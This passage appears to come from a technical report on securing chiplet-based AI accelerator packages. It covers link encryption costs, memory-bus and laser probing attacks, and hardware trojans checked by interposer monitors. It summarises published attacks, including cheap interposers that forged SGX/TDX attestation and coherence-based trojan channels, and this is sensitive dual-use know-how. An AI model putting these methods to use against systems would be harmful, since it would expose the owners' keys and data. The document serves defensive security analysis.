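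| PCIe | None of UCIe's own | PCIe IDE |
| CXL | None of UCIe's own | CXL IDE |
| Streaming | None | The designer |
| UCIe.mem | None | The designer |
| Management messages | Integrity, from version 4.0 | An SPDM session, or the designer |

A September 2025 post on the consortium's blog seems to contradict this table. Bhatnagar and colleagues wrote there that UCIe 3.0 and earlier versions introduced support for AES-based encryption. But the UCIe Consortium's published highlights for each version, including 4.0, mention no encryption of data traffic. Most likely, Bhatnagar and colleagues were counting the IDE that comes with PCIe and CXL. They also wrote that higher layers such as CXL can manage secure data sharing, and a joint work plan published by DMTF describes UCIe as relying on existing standards for security. Neustadter's 2022 *Secure High-Speed Interfaces with Ultra Low Latency Encryption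 & Authentication*, which shares an author with the blog post, stated that the industry was still defining security standards for UCIe.

Encryption for UCIe links is also sold as an add-on. Design & Reuse's *AIEA, Flexible GCM for UCIe links* lists an AES-GCM engine for UCIe 3.0. This is weaker evidence that UCIe itself lacks encryption, since vendors sell IDE engines separately too. Only the full specification could rule out an optional encryption feature missing from the summaries. Even so, integrators should not assume that a "UCIe-compliant" link is encrypted.

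The gap affects the most important link in the example package. Two compute dies that act as one processor would probably use a streaming protocol, because it has lower latency than PCIe or CXL. Their link would then have no built-in encryption.

Management channels are better protected because, according to TechPowerUp, UCIe 4.0's integrity protection covers messages in both directions. That protection would stop an attacker from changing "keep the debug port locked" to "unlock it" on the way from the security chiplet to a compute die, or from altering the die's answer.

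The public descriptions of these channels specify integrity protection but not secrecy, so dies must separately encrypt any keys they send over them. The descriptions also don't mention replay protection. If messages carried no counter or nonce, an attacker could record a legitimate unlock command and send it again later. An integrator should check the specification for replay protection before relying on the channels.

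### The cost for the example package

Suppose the two compute dies protect all traffic on their 5-terabyte-per-second link with full 16-byte tags. A tag on every 256-byte unit adds 16/256 = 6.25% to the traffic. If the link is already full, tags take up about 0.29 of its 5 terabytes per second. Spacing the tags further apart reduces this overhead, but a receiver that holds data back until the tag is checked then waits longer. The waiting times below assume that each engine handles its own stream at 32 gigabytes per second.

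| Data covered by one tag | Extra traffic | Time for the data to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 6.25% | 8 nanoseconds |
| 2,048 bytes (eight units) | 0.78% | 64 nanoseconds |
| 8,192 bytes (32 units) | 0.20% | 256 nanoseconds |

UCIe.mem would lose slightly more. *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets* (Peddie, 2026) reports that UCIe.mem uses 256-byte flits with up to 93.75% data efficiency, or 240 bytes of data per flit. A 16-byte tag would reduce that to 224 bytes, a loss of 6.7%.

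The engines take up more room than the tags. An engine that processes 16 bytes per cycle at 2 gigahertz handles 32 gigabytes per second, so 5 terabytes per second requires 157 engines. Each die needs that many to send and the same number to receive, for a total of 314 per die and 628 for the link. Commercial engines have similar throughput per pipeline. The largest version of Rambus's engine has twelve parallel pipelines and reaches 2.4 terabits per second, so each die would need 17 for each direction.

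*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) gives an area of 58,628 square micrometres for one AES-256 core in a 12-nanometre process. If each core could process 16 bytes per cycle at 2 gigahertz, 314 cores could encrypt about 10 terabytes per second. They would take up 18.4 square millimetres, or 2.3% of an 800-square-millimetre die. The circuits that compute the authentication tags would add to this area, and a newer process would reduce it.

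Power may be the larger obstacle. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for protecting the connection to ordinary memory modules, estimates that an AES engine built on a 45-nanometre process uses 89.3 milliwatts to encrypt 35.2 gigabits per second, or about 2.5 picojoules per bit. At the same energy per bit, encrypting and decrypting both directions of the example link would take about 400 watts. Engines built on current processes need much less, but even a tenth of that is 40 watts, about 4% of the power of a one-kilowatt accelerator.

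The added latency can be very low. The AES computation depends only on the key and the counter, so an engine can prepare the stream before the data arrives and then needs only an XOR. Neustadter advertises an added latency as low as zero cycles for CXL's cache and memory traffic. This is a vendor's best case and, according to SemiWiki, applies in skid mode, when the receiver doesn't wait for the tag.

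Doing the same work in software would take too much computation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that AES-GCM takes roughly 75 operations per byte on an NVIDIA H100. At 5 terabytes per second, that would be 375 trillion operations per second for one direction at one end of the link.

### Memory stacks, and what shipping accelerators encrypt

Links to memory usually need a different method. A stack returns data long after receiving it and in any order, so a simple message counter doesn't fit. The usual choice is AES-XTS, in which the processor encrypts data before writing it and decrypts it after reading it back. In simplified form, with two keys K₁ and K₂:

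M = AES_K₂(address)

C = AES_K₁(P ⊕ M) ⊕ M

The same data encrypts differently at different addresses. The memory stores only encrypted data, so it needs no keys or cryptographic circuits. Encryption doesn't increase the size of the data, but there is no authentication tag to reveal tampering. If an attacker alters a block, it decrypts to random-looking data, which the processor may use without detecting the change. Putting an old encrypted block back at the same address is worse, because it decrypts correctly.

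The memory needs circuits of its own to help detect replay on the link. *SecDDR* adds a key, an 8-byte counter and AES engines to a chip on the memory module, with an estimated power overhead below 5%. In an accelerator's memory stack, such circuits would naturally go in the logic die at the bottom, but the memory supplier would have to agree to build them in.

Synopsys' *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption* describes AES-XTS cores that work with HBM controllers, handle more than 4 terabits per second and add as few as four cycles of latency. If each of the example's eight stacks delivered 1 terabyte per second, about 16 such cores could handle all their traffic.

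The sale of these products doesn't prove that any accelerator uses them. The clearest public evidence of encryption in a shipping accelerator is for the H100. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that the H100 can encrypt PCIe traffic, with added latency, for confidential computing, which hides a customer's data from the cloud operator. The PCIe link leaves the package, as do the links between accelerators that are encrypted by UALinkSec, a scheme SemiWiki describes.

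There is no comparable public evidence for the link between two compute dies, or for the links to HBM, in any shipping accelerator. Manufacturers publish little about these connections, so some may be encrypted without outsiders knowing. But anyone who relies on such a package should assume that the data inside it travels unencrypted unless the manufacturer shows otherwise.

### Everything, control traffic only, or nothing

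Leaving all traffic inside the package unprotected is reasonable when the goal is to protect the owner and the owner keeps the machine in a guarded building. An attacker would have to open the package or have put a tap in the interposer beforehand. The choice seems harder to justify when the owner is the adversary, especially if the wires are easy to reach. The next section examines how hard they are to reach.

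Protecting only control traffic takes very little extra hardware. The small hash circuit in *AuthenTree* could compute message authentication codes for 64-byte messages at about 130 megabytes per second, enough for one direction of UCIe's simplest management connection, which carries 100. *InterPUF* objects that a package with 32 dies would need 32 copies of such a core, but each copy's area is negligible on a large compute die. Authenticating control traffic protects firmware loading, debug settings and the security chiplet's decisions, but an attacker can still alter the weights and results on the main links.

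Encrypting and authenticating all traffic between dies would stop an eavesdropper on the interposer from reading the model weights and would reveal any changes to the data. It would not stop a trojan in a compute die that holds the session keys, so the package would also need separate monitors that allow only permitted requests. Encrypting only the most sensitive data would reduce the overhead less than it seems, because that data includes the weights, which make up much of the memory traffic. Peddie points out that inference systems retrieve them repeatedly.

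Adding tags to the main link's data without encrypting it would take less computation, and the Rambus engine also supports this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that computing the tag takes about half as long as the AES work, so tags alone would take roughly a third of the time needed for both. This would suit a package whose users care more about whether its computations are genuine than whether they are secret.

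For the example package, authenticated control traffic with replay protection should be the minimum. Fully encrypting the compute link and the memory takes about 2% of die area and tens of watts, which is worthwhile mainly when the package holds valuable weights and its owner might try to extract them. In that case, the owner must not be able to turn encryption off. Commercial engines have a bypass mode that passes data through unencrypted, so the security chiplet should check that setting before it opens the links, and the attestation report should include the setting.

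## Protecting the wiring inside the package from probing

Whether encrypting the links is worth the area and power depends on how easily an attacker can reach the wires. Many designers assume that the package already keeps attackers out. *BOLT* (2025), which presents a design that uses accelerators with HBM to hide which database entries a program looks up, describes direct snooping on memory channels inside a package as extremely difficult. NVIDIA made a similar judgement for the H100. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its HBM while running. The chip relies on access controls, which restrict which circuits and programs may use the memory but do not stop someone from reading the wires.

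### Listening and interposing

Listening to a wire means picking up its signal while the connection keeps working. An attacker can touch the wire with a fine needle or, without touching anything, watch the transistors that drive it. This reveals data but doesn't change it.

Interposing means breaking the connection and passing the signal through an added device, which can alter, delay or redirect messages. The device has to connect to both sides of the break and keep up with the link. Security researchers call such devices interposers, but they are unrelated to the silicon interposer under the dies.

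An attacker can insert a device into the signal path at a server board's memory slot, but doing the same inside a package would require cutting the wires and reconnecting both ends.

### From circuit board to bonded stack

The table compares five kinds of wiring. The distances for the four inside a package are the ranges that UCIe supports.

| Wiring | Distance between contacts | What covers the wires | Signal | Access needed |
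|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module on a circuit board | 0.85 mm | Nothing at the slot | 1.1 volts for DDR5, the current server memory | Opening the server |
| Organic substrate | 100 to 130 µm | Dies and layers of resin | Under 1 volt, over up to 25 mm | Cutting into the substrate |
| Silicon bridge | 25 to 55 µm | The edges of two dies | Under 1 volt, over a few mm | Removing the lid, then cutting between or through dies |
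| Silicon interposer | 25 to 55 µm | Dies, except in the gaps between them | About 0.4 volts for HBM3 | As for a bridge |
| Directly bonded stack | 25 µm down to 1 µm or less | A die on each side | On-die logic levels, over a few µm | Thinning or separating the dies, which would probably destroy them |

Most memory stacks still use small solder bumps between their layers, so they fall between the last two rows.

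An interposer's wires are finer than its bumps but still coarse compared with the circuits on a modern die. Deric and Holcomb give a density of 500 to 1,000 wires per millimetre of die edge, which would put the wires 2 to 4 micrometres apart if they were spread over two layers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) relies on features on the most advanced dies being smaller than most focused-ion-beam tools can resolve, a protection that interposer wiring lacks.

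### Cheap attacks on server memory

Three studies published in 2025 describe attacks on trusted execution environments through wires that are easy to reach. These environments are protected areas that are meant to keep a cloud customer's program safe even from the machine's operator. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the protected data before sending it to memory.

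The Battering RAM attack places a small circuit between the processor and DDR4 memory, an older type of module. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, puts the circuit's cost below 50 euros. The circuit can redirect memory accesses while the machine is running. The talk abstract *Past the Perimeter* (TU Graz, 2026) explains that this defeats the firmware defences manufacturers introduced after an earlier attack by the same researchers. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker gets readable data from SGX memory and can break SEV's attestation on fully patched machines. The attack requires only brief physical access, so data-centre technicians or anyone who handles the memory modules in transit could carry it out.

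WireTap reads signals without altering them. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a device, built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, that extracted the key SGX uses for attestation. With that key, an attacker can run a program outside SGX and still present proof that SGX is protecting it.

The same group extended the attack to DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), again spending less than $1,000. They extracted a key from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and used it to forge attestation for both SGX and TDX. They also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. The attack worked even though their equipment could watch only one memory channel on servers that need at least sixteen.

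| Study | Memory | Equipment cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Secrecy of SGX memory, SEV attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation, secrecy of keys under SEV-SNP |

The attacks exploited deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted block, and did not break the AES cipher itself. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how an observer can use this to build a dictionary linking encrypted values to their originals if the data takes few different values. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that their attack mostly breaches confidentiality and Battering RAM mostly integrity, but that both exploit deterministic encryption. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers protected against alteration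 and replay. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up this protection to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, and a microcode update cannot restore it.

### Where the vendors drew the line

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel repeated that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

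*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists the goal of preventing devices placed on PCIe and DDR memory buses from leaking data or code, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues report that these include opening the package and probing the connection between the GPU and its HBM, which were excluded as highly impractical.

These limits make sense for a cloud provider that guards its own building, but not for a system that accepts any machine with a valid attestation report, regardless of where it is or who owns it. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain services that accepted machines this way. After the disclosure, some began checking that the hardware was in a trusted data centre.

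TEE.fail also affected AI accelerators without anyone opening one. It used the forged Intel attestation to present an NVIDIA attestation report from another computer as one from the attacker's machine. The check passed even though the workload ran unprotected. Sealing the accelerator well therefore adds little protection if the verifier cannot tell which machine the report came from.

### What carries over to a package

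Deterministic encryption has the same weakness inside a package. AES-XTS, the usual choice for memory, is deterministic, so if the example package used it for its HBM, somebody listening to the wires could still recognise repeated values. This matters little for model weights, which differ widely from one another and rarely change once loaded, but more for keys and other small secrets that a program uses repeatedly.

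Encrypting the data may also leave the addresses readable. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used unencrypted addresses on a server's memory bus to reconstruct a protected program's fine-grained access patterns (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*).

An attacker who reached the HBM wires on an H100 could read the data directly, because it is unencrypted. Gu and colleagues warn that GPU memory may hold keys that protect data in transit. The device's identity key should be safer, since it is stored in fuses that only one security processor can read. Newer products may encrypt HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for memory across 72 Rubin GPUs and their interconnects, but this isn't evidence of encrypted HBM, because access controls could also provide that protection.

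Interposing on HBM would cost more than the 2025 attacks did, because all three relied on removable memory modules and HBM stacks don't plug into a slot. An attacker would have to take a stack off, add a layer with thousands of connections and mount the stack again without breaking anything. The smugglers' workshops described earlier remove stacks without a state laboratory, though many of the stacks crack. Nobody appears to have published a working interposition device inside a finished package.

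Speed also makes probing harder. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that the WireTap capture ran at a reduced rate of 1,333 million transfers per second. If a stack in the example package delivers 1 terabyte per second over 1,024 data wires, each wire carries about 7.8 billion bits per second, nearly six times the WireTap rate.

But cost estimates for physical attacks have been much too high before. Chuang and colleagues point out that earlier work put the price of a memory-bus setup at around $170,000. This is a reason to be cautious about calling attacks inside packages "highly impractical", though it isn't evidence that they will become cheap too.

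### Reading a link with a laser

Researchers have listened to signals inside a package, but have not interposed on them. In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024), Deric, Mitard and colleagues probed an FPGA with three 16-nanometre dies on a silicon interposer. They removed the heatsink and lid but left the dies and wires intact. Infrared light passes through silicon, so they could observe the transistors from the back of the die with a laser microscope. The reflected light changes slightly with the voltage. The researchers assume an attacker would rent the microscope from a failure-analysis laboratory.

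The transistors that drive wires between dies are large because they have to charge a bump and several millimetres of wire. This makes them easier to find and read than ordinary circuits on the same die. With 100 readings averaged, the signal-to-noise ratio was 34.1 for a link driver and 12.3 for an ordinary register. Locating the points of interest on an unknown chip took a couple of hours.

This shows that an attacker can read a link inside a package, but attacking an accelerator would be harder. Deric and colleagues could program the FPGA to send any signal they liked, and the signals they used to locate the drivers alternated at only 100 megahertz. They argue that the same steps should work on a fixed-function chip, with a spare device for practice, but they did not demonstrate this. Cooling would also be a problem. Even the idle FPGA ran at 65 to 75 °C without its heatsink, and a kilowatt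 accelerator would need a cooling system that leaves the silicon visible.

In HBM, the memory's own drivers are under a stack of other dies, which should block the view. But the other end of the link is on the compute die, whose back is exposed once the lid is off, so an attacker might be able to read the memory traffic there. This is an inference from the FPGA result. Processes that route power through the back of the die would cover it with metal and make such readings harder.

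### Burying and shielding the wires

Designers can put sensitive wires in the lower layers of the interposer, with power or ground layers above them. An attacker would then have to cut through the upper layers without disturbing the power supply or shorting a neighbouring wire. This protection matters most in the gaps between dies, where no silicon covers the wires. The arrangement leaves fewer routes for other signals.

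Many links already have grounded wires between their signal wires to reduce interference. The grounded wires also make it harder to pick up a signal from its electric or magnetic field. A mesh that carries a monitored signal can also detect when it has been cut, which a plain ground layer can't do. A later section explains how such a mesh can protect the whole package.

Neither measure stops laser probing, which reads signals from the drivers in the die rather than from the wires. The drivers have to be large enough to drive the link on an interposer, but they could be smaller in a bonded stack, where the wires are shorter.

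### Sensing a probe

A probe needle adds capacitance to the wire it touches, so the driver takes longer to charge the wire. If the driver's resistance is R and the added capacitance is C, the signal arrives about 0.7RC later. With R = 50 ohms and C = 0.1 picofarads, the added delay is about 3.5 picoseconds.

The delay fingerprints described earlier might detect this. In Deric and Holcomb's measurements, the difference in delay between a pair of wires changed by an average of 0.47 picoseconds from one reading to the next, so a change of 3.5 picoseconds in one pair would stand out. But it would be hidden in the sum over all 144 pairs, which varied by an average of 68 picoseconds for an untouched chip. A sensor for probes therefore has to check each pair separately. Across 100,000 packages, that means 14.4 million comparisons each time they all start up, so the alarm threshold must be high enough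 to avoid constant false alarms.

Deric and Holcomb did not test the method with a real probe. Their design also measured fewer than 2% of the wires between two dies, so a probe on any other wire would go unnoticed.

Laser probing is harder to detect. Deric and colleagues used the same kind of sensor and found that the laser at full power slightly heated a wire, delaying its signal by 0.79 picoseconds. In the earlier heating test, the delay increased by about 1 picosecond per degree, so the laser's effect is similar to that of a temperature rise of less than one degree. Comparing the wire with a distant one cancels the effect of general warming, but not of heat from active circuits nearby. An attacker can also lower the laser's power, which reduces the delay roughly in proportion.

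### Making each reading different

The laser attack requires averaging many repetitions of the same signal, so a better defence is to prevent the signal from repeating. Deric and colleagues suggest that the sending die XOR its data with fresh random bits and send those bits alongside the masked data. The receiving die can undo the masking, but the values on the wires differ every time, even if an attacker restarts the package and makes it repeat the same work.

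The random bits need as much capacity as the data. This is practical on a slow management connection, but the example's compute link would need another 5 terabytes per second in each direction. Masking also fails against an attacker who can record the data and the random bits together in one pass, for example through a tap built into the interposer.

Encryption with a counter that never repeats and new keys at each start-up has the same benefit without sending the random bits, because both dies can generate the stream themselves. It also protects against a built-in tap. An attacker would next target the unencrypted data inside the die, where the transistors are smaller and harder to read. The data isn't completely safe there either. Deric and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used optical probing to extract decrypted configuration data from a 28-nanometre FPGA.

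### Is the package enough?

How much protection the wiring needs depends on the attacker. The package alone is probably enough against a technician with a few minutes and a cheap circuit, who can attack a memory slot but has no comparable way into a package.

This protection does nothing against a tap built into the interposer, and it isn't enough against an owner who has a laboratory and wants a small secret. An HBM3 stack returns 32 bytes at a time over 32 data wires, so an unencrypted 256-bit key could cross only those 32 wires. If finding and reading each wire took ten minutes, the attacker would need a little over five hours, assuming the laser could measure such fast signals and the accelerator could repeat the access.

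Copying everything would require reading all 8,192 data wires in the example's eight stacks, which would take 57 days at the same rate. The package would also have to repeat all its traffic for each reading. The package therefore protects a large set of weights better than it protects a key.

For the example package, long-term keys should never enter the memory stacks, and any temporary key sent between dies should be encrypted with a fresh counter. Burying the control wires and checking their delays would add some protection against probing needles at little cost. If the integrator also encrypts the memory, AES-XTS is better than nothing, but a scheme with changing counters and authentication would avoid the weakness behind the 2025 attacks.

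## Containing a die that may hold a hardware trojan

Authentication does not help against a die that left the foundry with a trojan inside. Such a die passes every check at start-up, and it can decrypt whatever its neighbours send it. A PUF does not reveal the trojan either, because the malicious circuit was already in the silicon when the maker recorded the reference response.

An integrator can try to find the trojan before using the die, or assume that it is there and limit what it can reach.

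### Trigger and payload

Most hardware trojans have a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a circuit that responds to a condition, such as a particular value on a bus or a sequence of events. The payload is the circuit that does the damage, for example by leaking a key, altering a result or stopping the chip. Until the trigger fires, the die works as its designers intended.

Random testing is unlikely to find a trojan whose trigger is rare enough. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester that tries a billion random values per second for a year has about a 0.17% chance of hitting it.

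### What a malicious die can reach

Besides reading, altering or diverting messages on a shared network, a malicious die may be able to change memory that it has no permission to use, by abusing cache coherence. Processor cores keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and a coherence protocol stops these copies from disagreeing. Before a core changes a piece of data, it requests exclusive ownership, and the other cores discard their copies. The protocol tracks which core has the latest version but does not check whether that core has permission to use the data, because the processor is supposed to have checked already. A trojan between the core and the network can skip that check and send valid coherence messages about other dies' memory.

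Chacon, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems*, simulated a trojan in one die of a processor with 64 cores in eight dies. The trojan changed a value from 1 to 5 in data belonging to a program on another die, and the program then read the 5 as its own data. The trojan was not on the path between that program and the memory. Security software could not have caught the change, since every message was legal under the cache coherence protocol.

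Coherence messages can also carry secrets out of a die. In *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* by Chacon, Mandal and colleagues (2021), a program on one die signals to a trojan on another by choosing which addresses to write to. The simulated protocol broadcasts ownership requests to all dies, so the trojan only has to monitor them. Sending 128 bits took 29 microseconds and used 0.013% of the network's capacity.

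Both studies simulated a protocol found in many AMD processors. An AI accelerator may keep its caches consistent in another way, so the attacks might not work on it without changes.

### Looking for the trojan first

Some detectors search the design files for suspicious circuits. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, hid trojan-like circuits in large designs, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. Their 2026 paper, *ADVERSARIAL*, argues that existing methods are impractical for chips with up to tens of billions of gates and proposes one whose running time grows linearly with the number of connections. It reports that the method clearly separated trojans from ordinary circuits in large designs. But an integrator rarely has the design files for a die it buys, and searching them cannot detect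 a trojan that the foundry added later.

Functional testing needs only the finished chip. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (*COVERT*, 2026) used a language model to write programs that push a processor into rare internal states, which might trigger a trojan. They developed the programs on one open-source processor, then ran them on two others, which they treated as black boxes. The programs reached 253 of 304 rare states (83%) on the processor with the same instruction set as the first, and 86 of 101 (85%) on the other. For triggers that need several rare events, coverage ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the processor.

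These figures count the triggers that the tests would fire, not the trojans they would catch, because a payload that leaks data may leave the test's output unchanged. Hasan and colleagues also counted a signal as rare if it was in its unusual state up to 5% of the time, but a careful attacker would choose a much rarer one. They left signals that never changed during ordinary programs off their list of events, though such signals would make attractive triggers.

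Power measurements can sometimes reveal a trojan before its trigger fires, because its circuits draw some current even while dormant. *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) trained a separate model for each of eight trojans on the frequency spectrum of an encryption circuit's power use. The models classified 89.6% of measurements correctly when the trojan was dormant and 92.3% when it was active. Accuracy on dormant trojans ranged from 77% to 100%. All the measurements for each trojan came from a single FPGA, so they did not include differences between chips. When the researchers simulated such differences, average accuracy on dormant trojans fell to as low as 80%.

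The reported results don't include a separate false-alarm rate. If the error rate were the same for clean and infected dies, and one die in 1,000 had a trojan, fewer than 1% of alarms would come from infected dies. Training also requires chips known to be clean. If the trojan is in the foundry's masks, every die has it, so there is no clean one for comparison.

Imaging has given the most convincing results on real silicon. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues split into attackers and defenders. The attackers altered ten logic cells (small standard circuits) in the design data for each of four chips, so that the chip and design no longer matched. The defenders removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design. They found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells.

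| Manufacturing process | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The area examined on the 28-nanometre chip was just under 1 square millimetre. At the same rates, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to image an 800-square-millimetre compute die, and the software would raise roughly 300,000 false alarms. Better equipment would help, but current accelerators also have much smaller features.

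*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalysed the same images with a better comparison method and detected all 40 changes. It also found pairs of cells that look alike but have opposite functions, including five pairs at 28 nanometres. In layouts of a small processor, swapping two or three such cells was enough to disable its privilege checks. Designers can avoid the lookalike cells in sensitive circuits with little overhead.

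Like other destructive tests, imaging can only be used on a sample of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope Magnetic Field Images* (2022) points out that a foundry could use a separate mask to put the trojan in only some of the chips, so a few clean samples would not show that the whole batch is clean.

Designers can also try to give a foundry no opportunity to add a trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, totalling 23 designers, hardened 7-nanometre chip layouts against three expert attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

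### An interposer that checks the traffic

Since no test can clear every die, the alternative is to check what the dies do while they run. An active interposer is a good place for these checks if all traffic between dies has to cross it. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) designed such a system in an earlier paper, also titled *2.5D Root of Trust*. It has four compute dies with a total of 64 small Arm cores, and four dies of shared memory. The interposer contains the ports that connect the dies to the network. These ports label each request with the sender's number, so a die cannot pose as another one. They also deliver to each die only the messages addressed to it, which prevents eavesdropping.

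A transaction monitor in front of each memory die applies two kinds of rules. Address rules specify which core may read or write which range of addresses, and the monitor blocks any request that no address rule allows. Data rules prohibit a core from writing a particular value to a particular range, for example to keep it from copying a secret key into shared memory. A trusted core inside the interposer sets the rules.

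In one simulated attack, core 2 has permission to use addresses ending in 0000 to 006C and 0074 to 0FFF. The address between these ranges, 0070, holds a result from core 1.

1. Core 2 sends a request to write the number 2 to address 0070.
2. The port labels the request as coming from core 2 and passes it on.
3. The monitor compares the sender and the address with its rules, and none of them allows the write.
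4. A filter drops the request before it reaches the memory.
5. Core 2 receives an error message and the trusted core receives an alert. Software there could cut off a core that keeps trying.

Core 2 gets the same error after the same delay whether an address is protected or unused, so it cannot map the protected areas by trial and error. The data rules are easier to get around because they match only fixed values, so they would miss a key that a trojan had scrambled before writing it.

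Because transaction monitors do not examine coherence messages, Chacon and colleagues designed coherence message checkers for the entry link from each die and for each memory controller. Each checker has a table that divides memory into regions and records whether each die has read access, read and write access, or no access to each region.

If core 2's die requests ownership of data in a region that belongs to another die, the checker at the entry link first confirms that the sender's number belongs to core 2's die and that the message has a valid type. It then looks up the region, finds no permission and raises a hardware exception that stops the whole system. Isolating only the offending die would be less drastic, but would require major protocol changes to prevent a deadlock. A trojan can therefore crash the package at any time, although it cannot change the other die's data.

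The checkers at the memory controllers prevent eavesdropping on broadcasts. They withhold each ownership request from dies that have no access to the region and send the requester the expected reply. With the checkers in place, the listening trojan in the simulation received none of the messages meant for it.

The protection is coarse. Each of the 64 regions covers 64 megabytes in the simulation, and would cover 4.5 gigabytes if the example package divided its 288 gigabytes of memory into 64 regions. The table also sets permissions for whole dies, so it does not protect one program from another on the same die. Both designs leave most of the software that would manage the rules to future work.

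### What the monitoring costs

Chacon and colleagues tested the checkers on a simulated system of eight dies with 64 cores that use the open RISC-V instruction set. Standard test programs ran about 4% slower on average. Williams and colleagues repeat this figure in their June 2026 review. One program slowed by about 27% because 68% of its requests missed the second-level cache and had to cross the interposer. When two programs ran at once, the results ranged from 5% slower to 6% faster, with speedups possible because filtering the broadcasts also reduces traffic. AI programs that constantly fetch weights from memory may have a slowdown closer to 27% than to 4%.

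The review also reports that a secured design with an active interposer used 3.2% less power and 18.5% less silicon than an unsecured design with a passive one. The savings came from moving the network and the voltage regulators out of the dies on top and into the interposer, which saved more than the security monitoring added. A package without such parts to move would not save anything.

Nabeel and colleagues made a fairer comparison between two active interposers, one with transaction monitors and one without. The monitors added 13% to the system's power and 9% to its logic area, and lengthened the slowest signal path by about 1%. The dies did not get larger. This was the smallest version they tested, with 16 address rules and 16 data rules per monitor. Each doubling of the number of rules roughly doubled most of these increases. The system's cores were very small, so the same monitors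 would probably add a smaller percentage to the power and logic area of a large processor.

None of these figures comes from a finished chip, and the simulated systems were far slower than an accelerator. The interposer in the coherence study ran at 250 megahertz with links up to 128 bits wide, so each link could carry at most 4 gigabytes per second. The link between the compute dies in the example package carries 1,250 times as much in each direction. A checker only has to read the start of each message, which would make wider links easier to handle, but it would be more realistic to begin by checking the management network and any requests to the security chiplet.

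### Who makes the interposer

An integrator who doesn't trust the die foundries can use split manufacturing, in which no single factory receives the whole design. With a passive interposer, the die foundries never see the wiring between dies. Williams and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for a foundry to choose a good target for a trojan. With an active interposer, the designer can also withhold some of the logic from those foundries.

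Split manufacturing hides less when each die is a complete product. A foundry that makes a whole compute die can recognise the circuits that hold its keys, however the die is wired to the rest of the package. Standard links such as UCIe also make that wiring easier to guess. Knechtel and Sinanoglu, who co-wrote the review, have also co-written papers on machine-learning attacks against split manufacturing.

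The monitors are only as trustworthy as the interposer. Williams and colleagues think a trusted foundry could realistically make the interposer, because an active interposer can use an old process, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, that domestic factories can offer. Older processes can also be easier to inspect. In the imaging test by Puschner and colleagues, the defenders found every change in the 65-nanometre chip and had the fewest false alarms on it.

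Nabeel and colleagues also require trusted assembly. They point to US defence programmes, in which an agency builds a small number of systems and can keep them in a trusted place. The assumption fits commercial accelerators less well, because an integrator that distrusted TSMC's dies would also need to find another company for the interposer and the assembly. The design also does not cover attacks by the package's owner.

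Halder and Ray count the interposer's foundry and the assembler among possible attackers, since either could add a trojan or reroute signals. A malicious interposer would be worse than a malicious die, because it could read all traffic and bypass the rules it is meant to enforce. Putting the monitors in a security chiplet on a passive interposer would not remove the problem and would force traffic to detour through that chiplet.

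Encrypting the links limits what a malicious interposer can read or change, but it also prevents an uncompromised one from applying data rules. Address rules could still work, because AES-GCM can authenticate a message's header without encrypting it. For the example package, combining encrypted links with address rules seems better than relying entirely on the interposer.

### Harm that breaks no rule

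A monitor checks where data goes, but not whether the data is correct. If a trojan in a compute die slightly changes the result of a calculation and writes it to the right address, the request complies with every rule. The die can also hide secrets in the content or timing of messages it is allowed to send. If it has its own connection out of the package, it can send secrets without crossing the interposer's checkers.

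Some attacks affect other dies without sending them a forbidden message. Chacon and colleagues exclude Rowhammer, in which a program reads its own memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Trojans that act through the shared power supply, covered in the next section, also bypass the monitors.

Nabeel and colleagues suggest catching wrong results by repeating calculations and taking a majority vote. The two compute dies in the example package would be poor at checking each other, for the same reason that they would be poor voters at start-up. The repeated calculations would have to run on hardware from a different designer and foundry, and repeating every calculation would at least double the computing needed.

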